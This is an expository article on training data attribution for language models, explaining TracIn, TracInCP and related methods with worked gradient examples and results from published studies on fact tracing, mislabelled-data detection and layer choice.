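# Finding influential training examples in language models by comparing gradients: TracIn and LESS

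## What it means for a training example to influence a model

Training data attribution scores training examples by how much each contributed to a given model output, called the query. When a language model names a capital city, repeats a slur or solves an equation, its developers may want to know which of its training texts are responsible. Given a query, an attribution method ranks the training examples from those that did most to produce that output to those that worked against it.

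Some methods search the training text for word-for-word matches to the model's output. Others, including TracIn (2020) and LESS (2024), compare gradients. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that gradient comparison can find influential examples that do not reproduce the output's wording. TracIn and LESS both rely on a little calculus and on a harder decision about what "contributed" means.

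### A model trains on one sentence

Suppose the training data contain the sentence "The capital of Peru is Lima." Given the preceding words, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next token, which may be a piece of a word). If it assigns "Lima" a probability of 0.1 after "The capital of Peru is", the loss on that word is the negative logarithm of 0.1, about 2.3. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be about 0.7, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. The loss on the whole sentence is the sum or average of the losses on its words.

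The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, of which a large model has billions. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry says how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Training moves the parameters the other way. One step of gradient descent on an example $z$ is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(z, \theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. (Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step separately for each parameter.) Developers rarely step on one sentence alone. They average the gradients over a minibatch, a group of examples from the training set, and step against the average. An epoch is one pass through the whole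 training set. At intervals the developers save a copy of the parameters, a checkpoint, and these copies are often all that remains of the path that training took.

A training step on the sentence about Lima makes "Lima" more probable in that sentence. The model uses the same parameters for every prediction, so the step also changes the loss on a question about Peru's capital, a recipe and a line of code. Gradient methods measure these changes in the loss on other text.

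### Dot product and cosine

Suppose a model has only two parameters, a query's gradient is (3, 4), and the gradient of a training example, A, is (1.5, 2). The dot product of the two gradients is the sum of the products of their matching entries: 3 × 1.5 + 4 × 2 = 12.5. If the learning rate is small enough, a gradient descent step on a training example lowers the query's loss by approximately the learning rate times the dot product. With a learning rate of 0.001, a step on A lowers the query's loss by about 0.0125.

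| Training example | Gradient | Length | Dot product with the query | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 12.5 | 1.00 |
| B | (10, 0) | 10 | 30 | 0.60 |
| C | (−4, 3) | 5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| D | (−3, −1) | 3.2 | −13 | −0.82 |

A step on C barely changes the query's loss, because C's gradient is at right angles to the query's. A step on D raises the loss. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced TracIn, calls an example that lowers the query's loss a proponent and one that raises it an opponent.

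The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction. A's gradient points in the same direction as the query's, so its cosine is 1. B's gradient points in a somewhat different direction, so its cosine is lower, but it has a larger dot product than A's because it is four times as long.

The dot product correctly describes the effect of one step, since a step on B does lower the query's loss more. But an example with a very long gradient can score high on many unrelated queries and outrank the examples specific to each. For this reason, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) adopted the cosine in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, though the resulting score no longer estimates a change in loss.

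### Three meanings of "influential"

Papers on attribution call a training example "influential" in three different senses: training on it lowered the query's loss at that step, removing it would have produced a different model, or it states the fact or shows the skill that appears in the output. An example can have one of these properties and lack the others.

Garima and colleagues define a training example's influence on a query as the total reduction in the query's loss over the training steps that used the example. If every step uses a single example, the influences of all the training examples add up exactly to the fall in the query's loss over the whole run. TracIn approximates these influences with gradient dot products at saved checkpoints. It therefore estimates what an example contributed to the actual training run, not what would change if the model were trained without it. Influence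 functions, an older family of methods, estimate the effect of removal using the curvature of the loss.

An example's credit can differ greatly from the effect of removing it when the training data contains many near-copies. Suppose the Lima sentence occurs fifty times in nearly identical forms. Several of the copies may have lowered the loss when training reached them, and each of those earns credit. Yet deleting any one copy would probably change nothing, because forty-nine remain. Garima and colleagues object that the removal test can therefore assign no effect to each copy, even though the copies together taught the model the fact. *Integrated Influence* (2025) makes the same objection in terms of information. Removing an example takes away only the information unique to it, and whatever it shares with other examples stays in the training set. The objection matters to someone who wants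 to know where the model learned that Lima is the capital, but not to someone deciding whether to delete one document, who needs to know that the deletion would accomplish nothing.

A reader can check whether a training example states a fact without using the model. Akyürek and colleagues called the search for the examples that taught a model a factual assertion "fact tracing". In their test on real facts, the correct answers were the training sentences that express the same fact as the query. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contributive attribution, which concerns how data shaped the model's behaviour, from corroborative attribution, which concerns sources that support the output.

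### BM25, a baseline that uses no model

An ordinary search engine can find passages that state a fact, using a standard ranking formula such as BM25. BM25 scores a passage by the query words it contains, ignoring word order. Rare words count for more than common ones, so a match on "Lima" outweighs a match on "the". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and a length correction keeps long passages from ranking high just because they contain more words. The formula doesn't use the language model, its gradients or its training history, and it takes very little compute.

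Akyürek and colleagues found that BM25, their baseline, retrieved fact-stating examples with higher precision than either of the two families of attribution methods they tested. BM25's weaknesses arise because it scores passages by the words they share with the query. *FASTTRACK* (2024) shows an example where BM25 ranked a passage that contradicts the query second and an unrelated passage third. It also reports that BM25's precision and recall both fell by a wide margin when the text was paraphrased. On tests where queries and training examples share their wording, BM25 has an advantage unrelated to how the model learned.

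*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that the meanings of "influential" differ. It compares BM25 with a gradient method, TrackStar, at the scale of pretraining, the initial training on general text. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages, then searched all of C4 for the sources of 5,415 factual queries, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". TrackStar compares gradients by cosine after correcting them for the optimizer and for curvature.

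They scored the results in two ways. Mean reciprocal rank measures whether the retrieved passages state the fact. A query scores 1 if the top passage states it, 1/2 if the first passage to state it is ranked second, and so on, and these scores are averaged over the queries. The second measure, which they call the tail-patch score, is how much training on a retrieved passage changes the model's probability of the answer. For each of a query's top ten passages, they took one training step from the final checkpoint on that passage alone and recorded the change in probability, then averaged the ten changes.

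| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 was about twice as good at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times as much effect on the model. BM25's retrieval errors do not explain TrackStar's larger effect. In a companion test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, Chang and colleagues took the training step on sentences already annotated as stating the fact. This raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's selections.

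A passage can raise the probability of an answer without containing the fact. When asked where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may be guessing based on an association between names and nationalities. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage included his birthplace, Amsterdam, which supports the answer indirectly. Other retrieved passages were irrelevant. For a question about the city where Cadillac was formed, TrackStar ranked an announcement for a comics podcast first.

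The tail-patch score measures the effect of one more step at the end of training, so it is close to the loss-lowering sense of influence and is weak evidence of what removing an example would do. It also favors gradient methods, because gradient similarity is itself an estimate of the effect of one step. Chang and colleagues chose it because retraining a model of this size without selected passages wasn't feasible. They also found that the gap between influential passages and passages that state the fact narrowed as models grew and trained on more text, with TrackStar's top passages stating the fact more often.

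### The leave-one-out effect

Removal has the most exact definition of the three. The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in the model's output when developers retrain it without that example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, write it as a difference of two losses on the query $q$:

$$\text{LOO}(z_i, q) = L(q, \theta_{-i}) - L(q, \theta),$$

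where $\theta$ are the final parameters after training on everything and $\theta_{-i}$ are the final parameters after training on everything except $z_i$. A positive value means that the query's loss is higher without the example, so the example was helping.

Measuring the effect for all $n$ examples takes $n + 1$ training runs, one on the full set and one with each example left out. For C4, that would mean 365 million runs beyond the first, when even one is expensive. Storing the trained models avoids retraining for later queries but doesn't reduce the cost of the initial runs.

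Two training runs on the same data give different models if they start from different random parameters or take the examples in a different order. This variation can hide the effect of one missing example, so the remedy is to repeat the runs and average the results. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of models needed for one example grows as $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the tolerated error, so halving the error takes four times as many models. A test that takes less compute leaves out many examples at a time. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) checked attribution scores for GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) against the outputs of models retrained on subsets of the data.

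An experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) shows how noise between training runs can hide the effect of leaving out one example. It used a network small enough to train thousands of times, on a table of measurements of concrete. On individual runs, the predicted and measured effects of leaving out single examples had a correlation near zero. Averaged over very many runs, the results did depend slightly on which example was left out, and the attribution method predicted those differences. Leaving out an example can therefore have an effect that is undetectable in a single retraining, so a low correlation with single retrainings is weak evidence against an attribution method.

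Adding up individual effects does not give the effect of a group either. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) state that the methods in *Bergson*, their software library for data attribution, assume that removing a set of examples has roughly the same effect as adding up the effects of removing each one separately. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the joint effect of related examples is generally larger than that sum. The fifty copies of the Lima sentence are an extreme case, because removing any one copy has almost no effect, while removing all fifty may remove everything the model knows about the fact they state.

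### What the rankings are for

One of the first uses of influence estimates was finding faulty data. Training on a mislabelled example tends to lower the model's loss on that same example a lot, because few other examples teach the model its wrong label. Garima and colleagues therefore rank training examples by their influence on themselves, so that a person can inspect the top of the list. To find poisoned data, which an attacker has planted to manipulate particular predictions, an investigator starts from a suspicious output and looks for the training examples that influenced it. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a related task, in which a method must find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, given other unsafe examples as queries.

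Developers also use attribution to explain a behaviour and then remove it through training. Quirke and colleagues describe work that traced emergent misalignment, a broad turn toward harmful behaviour after narrow fine-tuning, to the responsible training data. Filtering out that data reduced the behaviour about as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text. Deleting data is not always as effective. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment on toxic output in a model of 160 million parameters. Dropping the 10% of documents ranked most influential cut toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents cut it by 33% but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. Deleting whole documents was part of the problem, because the document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When the experimenters instead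 suppressed selected tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

LESS is meant for choosing fine-tuning data. Given a few examples of a target task, it tries to select from a large pool the training examples most likely to improve the model on that task. This requires predicting the effect of future training, and none of the three meanings of influence provides that prediction. Matlin and colleagues point out that data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it. Data that had no effect earlier may also become useful once the model has learned what that data presupposes. Jiao and colleagues compared attribution methods on data selection, toxic example filtering and fact tracing, and no method was best on all three. In some applications, simple baselines that use no attribution matched or beat the attribution methods.

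## How TracIn scores examples from saved checkpoints

Garima and colleagues derived TracIn from an exact but impractical score, which they approximated in stages until they could compute it using only the gradients of the loss at a few saved checkpoints.

### The exact score

Suppose that a model trains on one example per step, and write $z_t$ for the example at step $t$. The exact score of a training example $z$ for a query $q$ adds up the drops in the query's loss over all the steps that used $z$:

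$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z, q) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[ L(q, \theta_t) - L(q, \theta_{t+1}) \big].$$

In an invented example, a model trains for four steps, alternating between the sentence "The capital of Peru is Lima" and a recipe. The query is a question about Peru's capital, together with the correct answer.

| Step | Training example | Query loss before | Query loss after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
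| 1 | Lima sentence | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Recipe | 1.9 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | Lima sentence | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Recipe | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The Lima sentence scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, and the recipe scores −0.1 + 0.1 = 0. Together they score 1.0, which is exactly how far the query's loss fell over the run, from 2.3 to 1.3. Garima and colleagues prove that the same is true of any run of $T$ steps on $n$ examples:

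$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{TracInIdeal}(z_i, q) = L(q, \theta_0) - L(q, \theta_T).$$

The loss after one step is also the loss before the next, so in the sum over all steps, every intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, leaving only the first and last losses. The idea comes from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which gives the change in a function between two points as the sum of its small changes along the path. Drops and rises can also cancel within one example's score. The recipe changed the query's loss twice and still scored zero, so a zero score doesn't prove that an example had no effect.

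To compute these scores, developers would have to measure the query's loss before and after every step, so they would need to know the query before training began or save the parameters after every step. The definition also fails for minibatches, because each step produces one change in the query's loss for the whole batch, and the definition gives no way to divide that change among the examples.

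### From loss changes to gradients

Gradients solve both the measuring problem and the dividing problem, at the price of an approximation. One training step moves the parameters only slightly, and over such a short distance the loss is close to a straight line:

$$L(q, \theta_{t+1}) \approx L(q, \theta_t) + \nabla L(q, \theta_t) \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t).$$

Under gradient descent the movement $\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$ equals $-\eta_t \nabla L(z_t, \theta_t)$. Substituting this and rearranging gives

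$$L(q, \theta_t) - L(q, \theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t \, \nabla L(q, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z_t, \theta_t).$$

This is the dot-product rule from the first section. The omitted terms are of order $\eta_t^2$, so halving the learning rate cuts the error of a step to about a quarter.

For a minibatch of $b$ examples, the predicted drop becomes an average of $b$ dot products, one for each example, and Garima and colleagues credit each example with its own term. Summed over all the batches $B_t$ that contained $z$, these terms make up TracIn:

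$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \frac{1}{b} \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \eta_t \, \nabla L(q, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_t).$$

Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that dividing the measured drop equally among the examples, though simpler, cannot separate those that helped from those that hurt. Suppose a batch contains two examples whose gradients have dot products of 4 and −4 with the query's gradient, and the learning rate is 0.1. The predicted change in the query's loss is zero, so an equal split gives both examples zero. TracIn multiplies each dot product by the learning rate and divides by the batch size, which gives the first example +0.2 and the second −0.2.

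*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) gives a further justification for this division. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides a joint result among players according to what each one adds, averaged over all the groups of other players it could join. Here the players are the examples in a batch, and the result is the change in the query's loss. Under the straight-line approximation, an example adds the same amount whichever others are present, so its Shapley value is its TracIn term. The justification weakens if the approximation is poor, because the next term of the expansion involves the curvature of the loss and multiplies the gradients of examples in pairs, so an example's contribution depends on the rest of the batch.

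Garima and colleagues checked the approximation on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a network with 240,000 parameters. For 100 randomly chosen queries, they compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at every training step and found a correlation of 0.978. On GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found that the predicted change was generally within 10% of the actual one, and within 4% when they included the curvature term. These results are good evidence that the straight-line approximation works for single steps, but they don't show whether a score summed over a whole run matches the effect of retraining. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.11 between scores based on this assumption and true contributions under Adam. LESS tries to correct this mismatch.

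### Replacing the full run with checkpoints

TracIn still requires the parameters at every step and a record of which examples were in each batch. Anyone who wanted to score a new query would in effect have to replay the training run. The practical version, TracInCP, uses $k$ checkpoints that the developers saved along the way:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla L(z, \theta_{t_i}) \cdot \nabla L(q, \theta_{t_i}).$$

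Here $\theta_{t_i}$ is the parameters at checkpoint $i$, and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate between checkpoints $i-1$ and $i$. The formula omits the factor $1/b$, which does not affect the ranking if all batches are the same size.

The derivation assumes that training uses each example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints, and that the learning rate stays constant between them. It also replaces the parameters at the time the example is used with those saved at the next checkpoint. By then, the model has already trained on the example, so the example's gradient may have shrunk.

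TracInCP assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints. This holds if developers save a checkpoint after every epoch and use all of them. If they use only every thirtieth checkpoint, training visits each example thirty times in between. This affects all examples alike, so it need not change their ranking, but the scores no longer add up to the total fall in loss. If a language model passes over its pretraining text only once, training visits each passage too few times for the assumption to hold. With ten checkpoints, TracInCP evaluates every passage ten times, although the model trained on it once.

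Garima and colleagues regard TracInCP as useful even where the assumption fails, because its formula also estimates how much an example would have lowered the query's loss if training had used it at each of the checkpoints. *Simfluence* (2023) notes that this estimate is hypothetical, since the actual training step at any given checkpoint probably used some other example. Under this interpretation, an investigator can even score text from outside the training set, but the score is not evidence that the text helped to produce the model.

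Using the same checkpoints for all examples removes the effect of the order in which training took them. Two identical copies of an example will rarely be in the same batch, so TracIn evaluates them with different parameters, and according to Hammoudeh and Lowd, their scores can differ by several orders of magnitude. TracInCP always gives identical copies the same score. Hammoudeh and Lowd conclude that TracInCP comes closer than TracIn to an example's expected influence, averaged over possible orderings, and they report that it routinely outperforms TracIn. TracInCP needs the gradient of every training example at every checkpoint, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of examples, parameters and checkpoints.

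### Two checkpoints that disagree

Suppose a model has two parameters and two saved checkpoints, with a learning rate of 0.1 at both. Each contribution in the table is 0.1 times the dot product of the example's gradient and the query's.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | TracInCP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query's gradient | (1, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | |
| A's gradient | (2, 1) | (0.2, −0.4) | |
| B's gradient | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | |
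| A's contribution | 0.1 × 4 = 0.40 | 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.01 | 0.39 |
| B's contribution | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.20 |

TracInCP ranks A first, with almost twice B's score. Using the last checkpoint alone would rank B first and make A look like a weak opponent, because by then the model had already learned most of what it could learn from A about the query. A method that uses only the final model can therefore miss an example that had a large influence earlier in training.

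TracInCP weights each checkpoint by its learning rate. If the rate had fallen to 0.01 by checkpoint 2, B's second contribution would shrink from 0.10 to 0.01 and its total from 0.20 to 0.11. Most training schedules lower the learning rate over time, so TracInCP usually gives early checkpoints more weight.

In real data, the opponents can be more informative than the proponents. Garima and colleagues trained a classifier to sort Wikipedia articles into 14 categories from their titles and abstracts, then scored its training data using six evenly spaced checkpoints. One query was a biography of Manuel Azaña, a president of the Second Spanish Republic, which the model correctly classified as "office holder". The top proponents were biographies of other officials. The top three opponents were all labeled "artist": a Polish Renaissance poet and an American pop singer who were also politicians,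 and an Irish musician whose father was a politician. These biographies associate political language with "artist", which is the wrong category for Azaña.

Garima and colleagues saw this pattern only after removing the training examples that the model misclassified. These examples have a high loss and so large gradients, which make them strong proponents or opponents of many queries. The raw ranking therefore mixes examples specific to the query with examples that are difficult for the model.

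### Self-influence and wrong labels

An example can also serve as its own query. The dot product of a gradient with itself is the square of its length, so an example's self-influence is

$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \lVert \nabla L(z, \theta_{t_i}) \rVert^2.$$

Self-influence is never negative and depends only on gradient norms and learning rates. In the example above, A's self-influence is 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52, and B's is 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.40. Mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence, because the gradient on a wrong label stays large until the model memorises that label.

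Garima and colleagues used this to build a test with known answers from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. Their image classifier reached 93.4% test accuracy when trained on the correct labels. For 10% of the training images, they replaced the correct label with the wrong class that the trained model rated most probable. Training on the altered data cut test accuracy to 87.0%. They then ranked the images with TracInCP, influence functions and representer points, which express a prediction as a weighted sum of contributions from the training examples.

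The first 20% of TracInCP's ranking, or 10,000 images, contained more than 80% of the 5,000 wrong labels. The other methods had found less than 50% by that point, and checking the images in random order would have found about 20%. Correcting the labels TracInCP found also improved test accuracy more than correcting those the other methods found.

The result is weak evidence about how influence functions perform on a whole network, because all three methods used only the last layer. Inverting the Hessian for the full model took too much computation. The methods also had unequal information, since TracInCP used a checkpoint from every thirtieth epoch of a 270-epoch run and the other two methods worked from the end of training. By then, the network fitted 99.6% of its training labels, so it had memorised at least 96% of the wrong ones.

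When a model memorises an example, the gradient used to compute the example's self-influence shrinks greatly. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why for classifiers trained with the usual negative-logarithm loss. If the model gives the label a probability $p$, the gradient contains the factor $1 - p$, and self-influence contains $(1 - p)^2$. When $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.99, $(1 - p)^2$ falls from 0.81 to 0.0001.

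Li and colleagues measured the loss of signal in 22 image-classification settings with wrong labels. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Self-influence averaged 0.827 at the final model and 0.935 when summed over five checkpoints. In nine text-classification settings, the sum over checkpoints averaged only 0.760, but the standard scores that used just the final model were close to chance, at 0.53 to 0.58. Access to earlier checkpoints could therefore explain much of TracInCP's lead in the 2020 test.

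Li and colleagues also compared TracIn with a much simpler score, the loss on each example after the second epoch, which needs one checkpoint and no gradients. They tested both in eight of the image settings. The loss had the higher AUC in seven and was 0.001 behind in the other. A good result on mislabelled data is therefore weak evidence that TracIn can trace an output to its sources. Tracing depends entirely on comparing the gradients of different examples, which self-influence never does.

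The MNIST test in the 2020 paper removed some of the CIFAR-10 test's limitations. The network was small enough for Garima and colleagues to apply both TracIn and influence functions to all its parameters, and to calculate TracIn at every training step. TracIn again found a larger share of the wrong labels than influence functions or representer points, although the influence functions came from a randomised approximation that produced noisy scores. The step-by-step version found the wrong labels only somewhat faster than TracInCP, so little was lost by using checkpoints. *f-INE* (2025) introduces a method designed to allow for training randomness. It reports that, in an MNIST test with 20% of labels changed at random, this method was about level with TracIn and only 3.83% better than influence functions on average.

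Results also depend on the kind of error. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) tested four ways of using TracIn scores to find bad data, on three image datasets and three tabular datasets. Self-influence was the best of the four at finding randomly changed labels. It did worse when few labels were wrong, and much worse when all the errors were in one class. It also failed to find images inserted from an unrelated dataset under an arbitrary label. The model classified these images with 100% accuracy, so they were not hard for it to learn.

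TracIn also has difficulty detecting systematic label errors. When Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset, to a similar class, TracIn's AUC was 0.709. On the same kind of network, its AUC was 0.918 when they changed 60% of the labels at random. Human annotators often confuse similar classes, so tests with random errors probably overstate how well self-influence works on real data.

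### Which checkpoints to use

According to *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), the only setting a TracIn user has to choose is which checkpoints to use. In practice, users tend to space the checkpoints evenly and choose how many to use based on the available computing power.

Garima and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from when the loss is falling steadily, and taking more of them where it falls fastest. They advise against using checkpoints from the very start of training, when the loss fluctuates. Checkpoints saved after the model has converged add little because the gradients are tiny, and using only the final checkpoint can give noisy results.

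"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" compared ways of choosing checkpoints on MNIST by measuring how closely TracInCP's scores matched those of the step-by-step version. A single checkpoint from the middle of training gave a closer match than the last one. Adding checkpoints improved the match, and checkpoints with large drops in loss worked better than the same number of evenly spaced ones.

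Different checkpoints also reveal different errors. In the CIFAR-10 test, Garima and colleagues counted the mislabelled images in the first 10% of the ranking from each of three checkpoints. The 30th checkpoint's ranking had relatively more mislabelled deer and frogs in that portion, and the 150th's had more mislabelled trucks. Garima and colleagues suggest that the model learns to recognise different classes at different times. If so, a ranking from one checkpoint would favour errors in the classes the model was learning at that point.

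The weights on the checkpoints mattered less. The learning rate in the CIFAR-10 run ended at a thousandth of its peak, so the formula gave the last checkpoint a thousandth of the weight of the first. But weighting all the checkpoints equally found a similar share of the errors. Garima and colleagues took this as support for omitting the learning rate, though a test of self-influence on one dataset doesn't show that rankings for other queries would be equally stable.

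Later work has largely followed the 2020 advice. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) uses three checkpoints, chosen where the loss on held-out data had dropped substantially. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024), which adapts TracIn to image generators, also recommends choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is steadily declining. It reports that some training examples have an unusually long gradient at one checkpoint. If the sum includes that checkpoint, those examples appear influential for many queries, and the other checkpoints have little effect on their scores.

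Wang and colleagues found that general text contributed relatively heavily early in GPT-2's training, whatever the query. Later, its contribution faded and text related to the query's subject became dominant. Scoring with early checkpoints is therefore more likely to find text that taught the model basic language patterns, while later checkpoints favor text on the query's topic.

The advice to avoid the start of training doesn't suit every purpose. Li and colleagues got their best results on mislabelled images from models that had trained for only two epochs, although these models had already learned general visual features in pretraining. Myrtakis and colleagues trained a network from scratch on a table with one rare class. Self-influence in the first epoch picked out every example of that class, while summing it over all ten epochs picked out almost none.

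## Which gradients to compare: layers, text length and compression

A language model's gradient can have billions of entries, and the text it is computed from can be one word or a thousand words long. When we apply TracInCP to such a model, the ranking of training examples depends on which parameters we include, how we treat texts of different lengths, and how we compress the gradients enough to store them.

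### The case against the last layer

Every layer of a model contributes its own stretch of the gradient, so the dot product of two gradients is a sum with one term per layer:

$$\nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(q) = \sum_{\ell} \nabla_{\ell} L(z) \cdot \nabla_{\ell} L(q).$$

Leaving out a layer drops its term. Researchers often kept only the last layer to save computation, as Garima and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argued that the last layer is the wrong one to keep for text in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*.

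Their reason is what they call the cancellation effect. Different training examples may push a parameter in opposite directions, so that it barely changes and has little to do with what the model learned. If the individual gradients are still large, that parameter adds a large positive or negative amount to every example's score. Most examples then have large scores, which makes the ones that matter harder to pick out.

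To measure the effect for a group of parameters $W$, Yeh and colleagues divide the total length of all the pushes by the distance the parameters moved:

$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \sum_i \eta_c \lVert \nabla_W L(z_i, \theta_c) \rVert}{\sum_c \lVert W_{c+1} - W_c \rVert},$$

where $c$ runs over checkpoints and $i$ over training examples. They tried it on a small network that sorts news stories into four topics. Outside its word embeddings, the network had 21,222 parameters, of which 102 were biases, constants that a layer adds whatever its input. The biases had slightly more total gradient length than all the other weights together, yet moved only a sixth as far. Their cancellation ratio was 16,789, against 2,555 for the weights.

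Yeh and colleagues then deleted each query's top proponents, retrained the network and measured its prediction for the correct class. If a ranking is good, the prediction should fall a lot after proponents are deleted and rise a lot after opponents are deleted. Deleting proponents lowered the prediction by 0.036 on average when the score included the biases, and by 0.065 when it did not. The same test also gave different results for different layers.

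| Layer used for the score | Average cosine between examples | Cancellation ratio | Change after deleting proponents | Change after deleting opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | – | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

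In the last two layers, the gradients of unrelated examples point in somewhat similar directions, which makes the examples harder to tell apart. Deleting the training examples that seemed, based on last-layer gradients, to hurt the prediction (its "opponents") even made the prediction worse.

The embedding layer holds one vector per word, and a text's gradient is zero for every word it does not contain. The dot product is therefore a sum over the words that two texts share. Each shared word's contribution depends on context, because the gradient of its vector passes back through all the higher layers. In one set of sentence pairs, "not" contributed 0.34 to the score between two sentences about disliking something, but −0.05 when the second sentence used it in "not only". Texts with no words in common still share the start and end markers that many models add to every input.

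Yeh and colleagues tested both kinds of gradient on BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to recognise toxic comments. For each of 40 queries, they deleted between 10 and 100 proponents at a time and retrained ten times at each size. The prediction for the correct class fell by 0.100 on average with embedding gradients and by 0.013 with last-layer gradients. On news stories, the falls were 0.166 and 0.021. Shared vocabulary explains part of the advantage of embedding gradients. A score that multiplied word overlap by a simple loss term produced a fall of 0.067 on the toxic comments, well above the last layer's 0.013. When the candidates were only the tenth of the training set with the least overlap, the falls were 0.018 with embedding gradients and 0.006 with last-layer gradients, and even this required freezing the embeddings during training.

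These experiments show that the last layer is a poor choice for text classifiers. The evidence for the first layer is weaker, because on BERT Yeh and colleagues compared it only with the last layer. They also caution that the finding may not hold for models that generate text.

### The 2025 reply

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested the layers in between on four models with 355 million to 7 billion parameters. They flipped 20% of the training labels in eight language-understanding datasets and fine-tuned each model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They scored up to 4,500 training examples against 500 validation examples, removed the lowest-scoring 30%, retrained and measured test accuracy, using ten random seeds for each setting.

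The embeddings did have low cancellation, with a ratio of 3.5 on Mistral 7B against 20.5 for the classification head, the final layer that outputs the label. But across layers, the ratio had little or no correlation with accuracy after filtering. Vitel and Chhabra also prove that adding a parameter with high cancellation can improve a ranking, though not that it usually does. If a mislabelled and a correctly labelled example push a parameter equally hard in opposite directions, the parameter doesn't move, but the opposite gradients still distinguish the two examples.

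The table gives their results for TracIn. The win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons, on the same dataset and seed, in which filtering with a given choice of layers gave the higher accuracy.

| Layers used for the TracIn score | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| First quarter of attention layers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
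| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

For TracIn, the reply confirms the half of the 2022 argument that says gradients from the end of the network are the worst ones to compare. The embeddings worked best only on RoBERTa, the smallest model, while early or middle attention layers did better on the other three. The Llama results deserve little weight, because on that model no combination of layers and scoring method beat removing 30% of the data at random.

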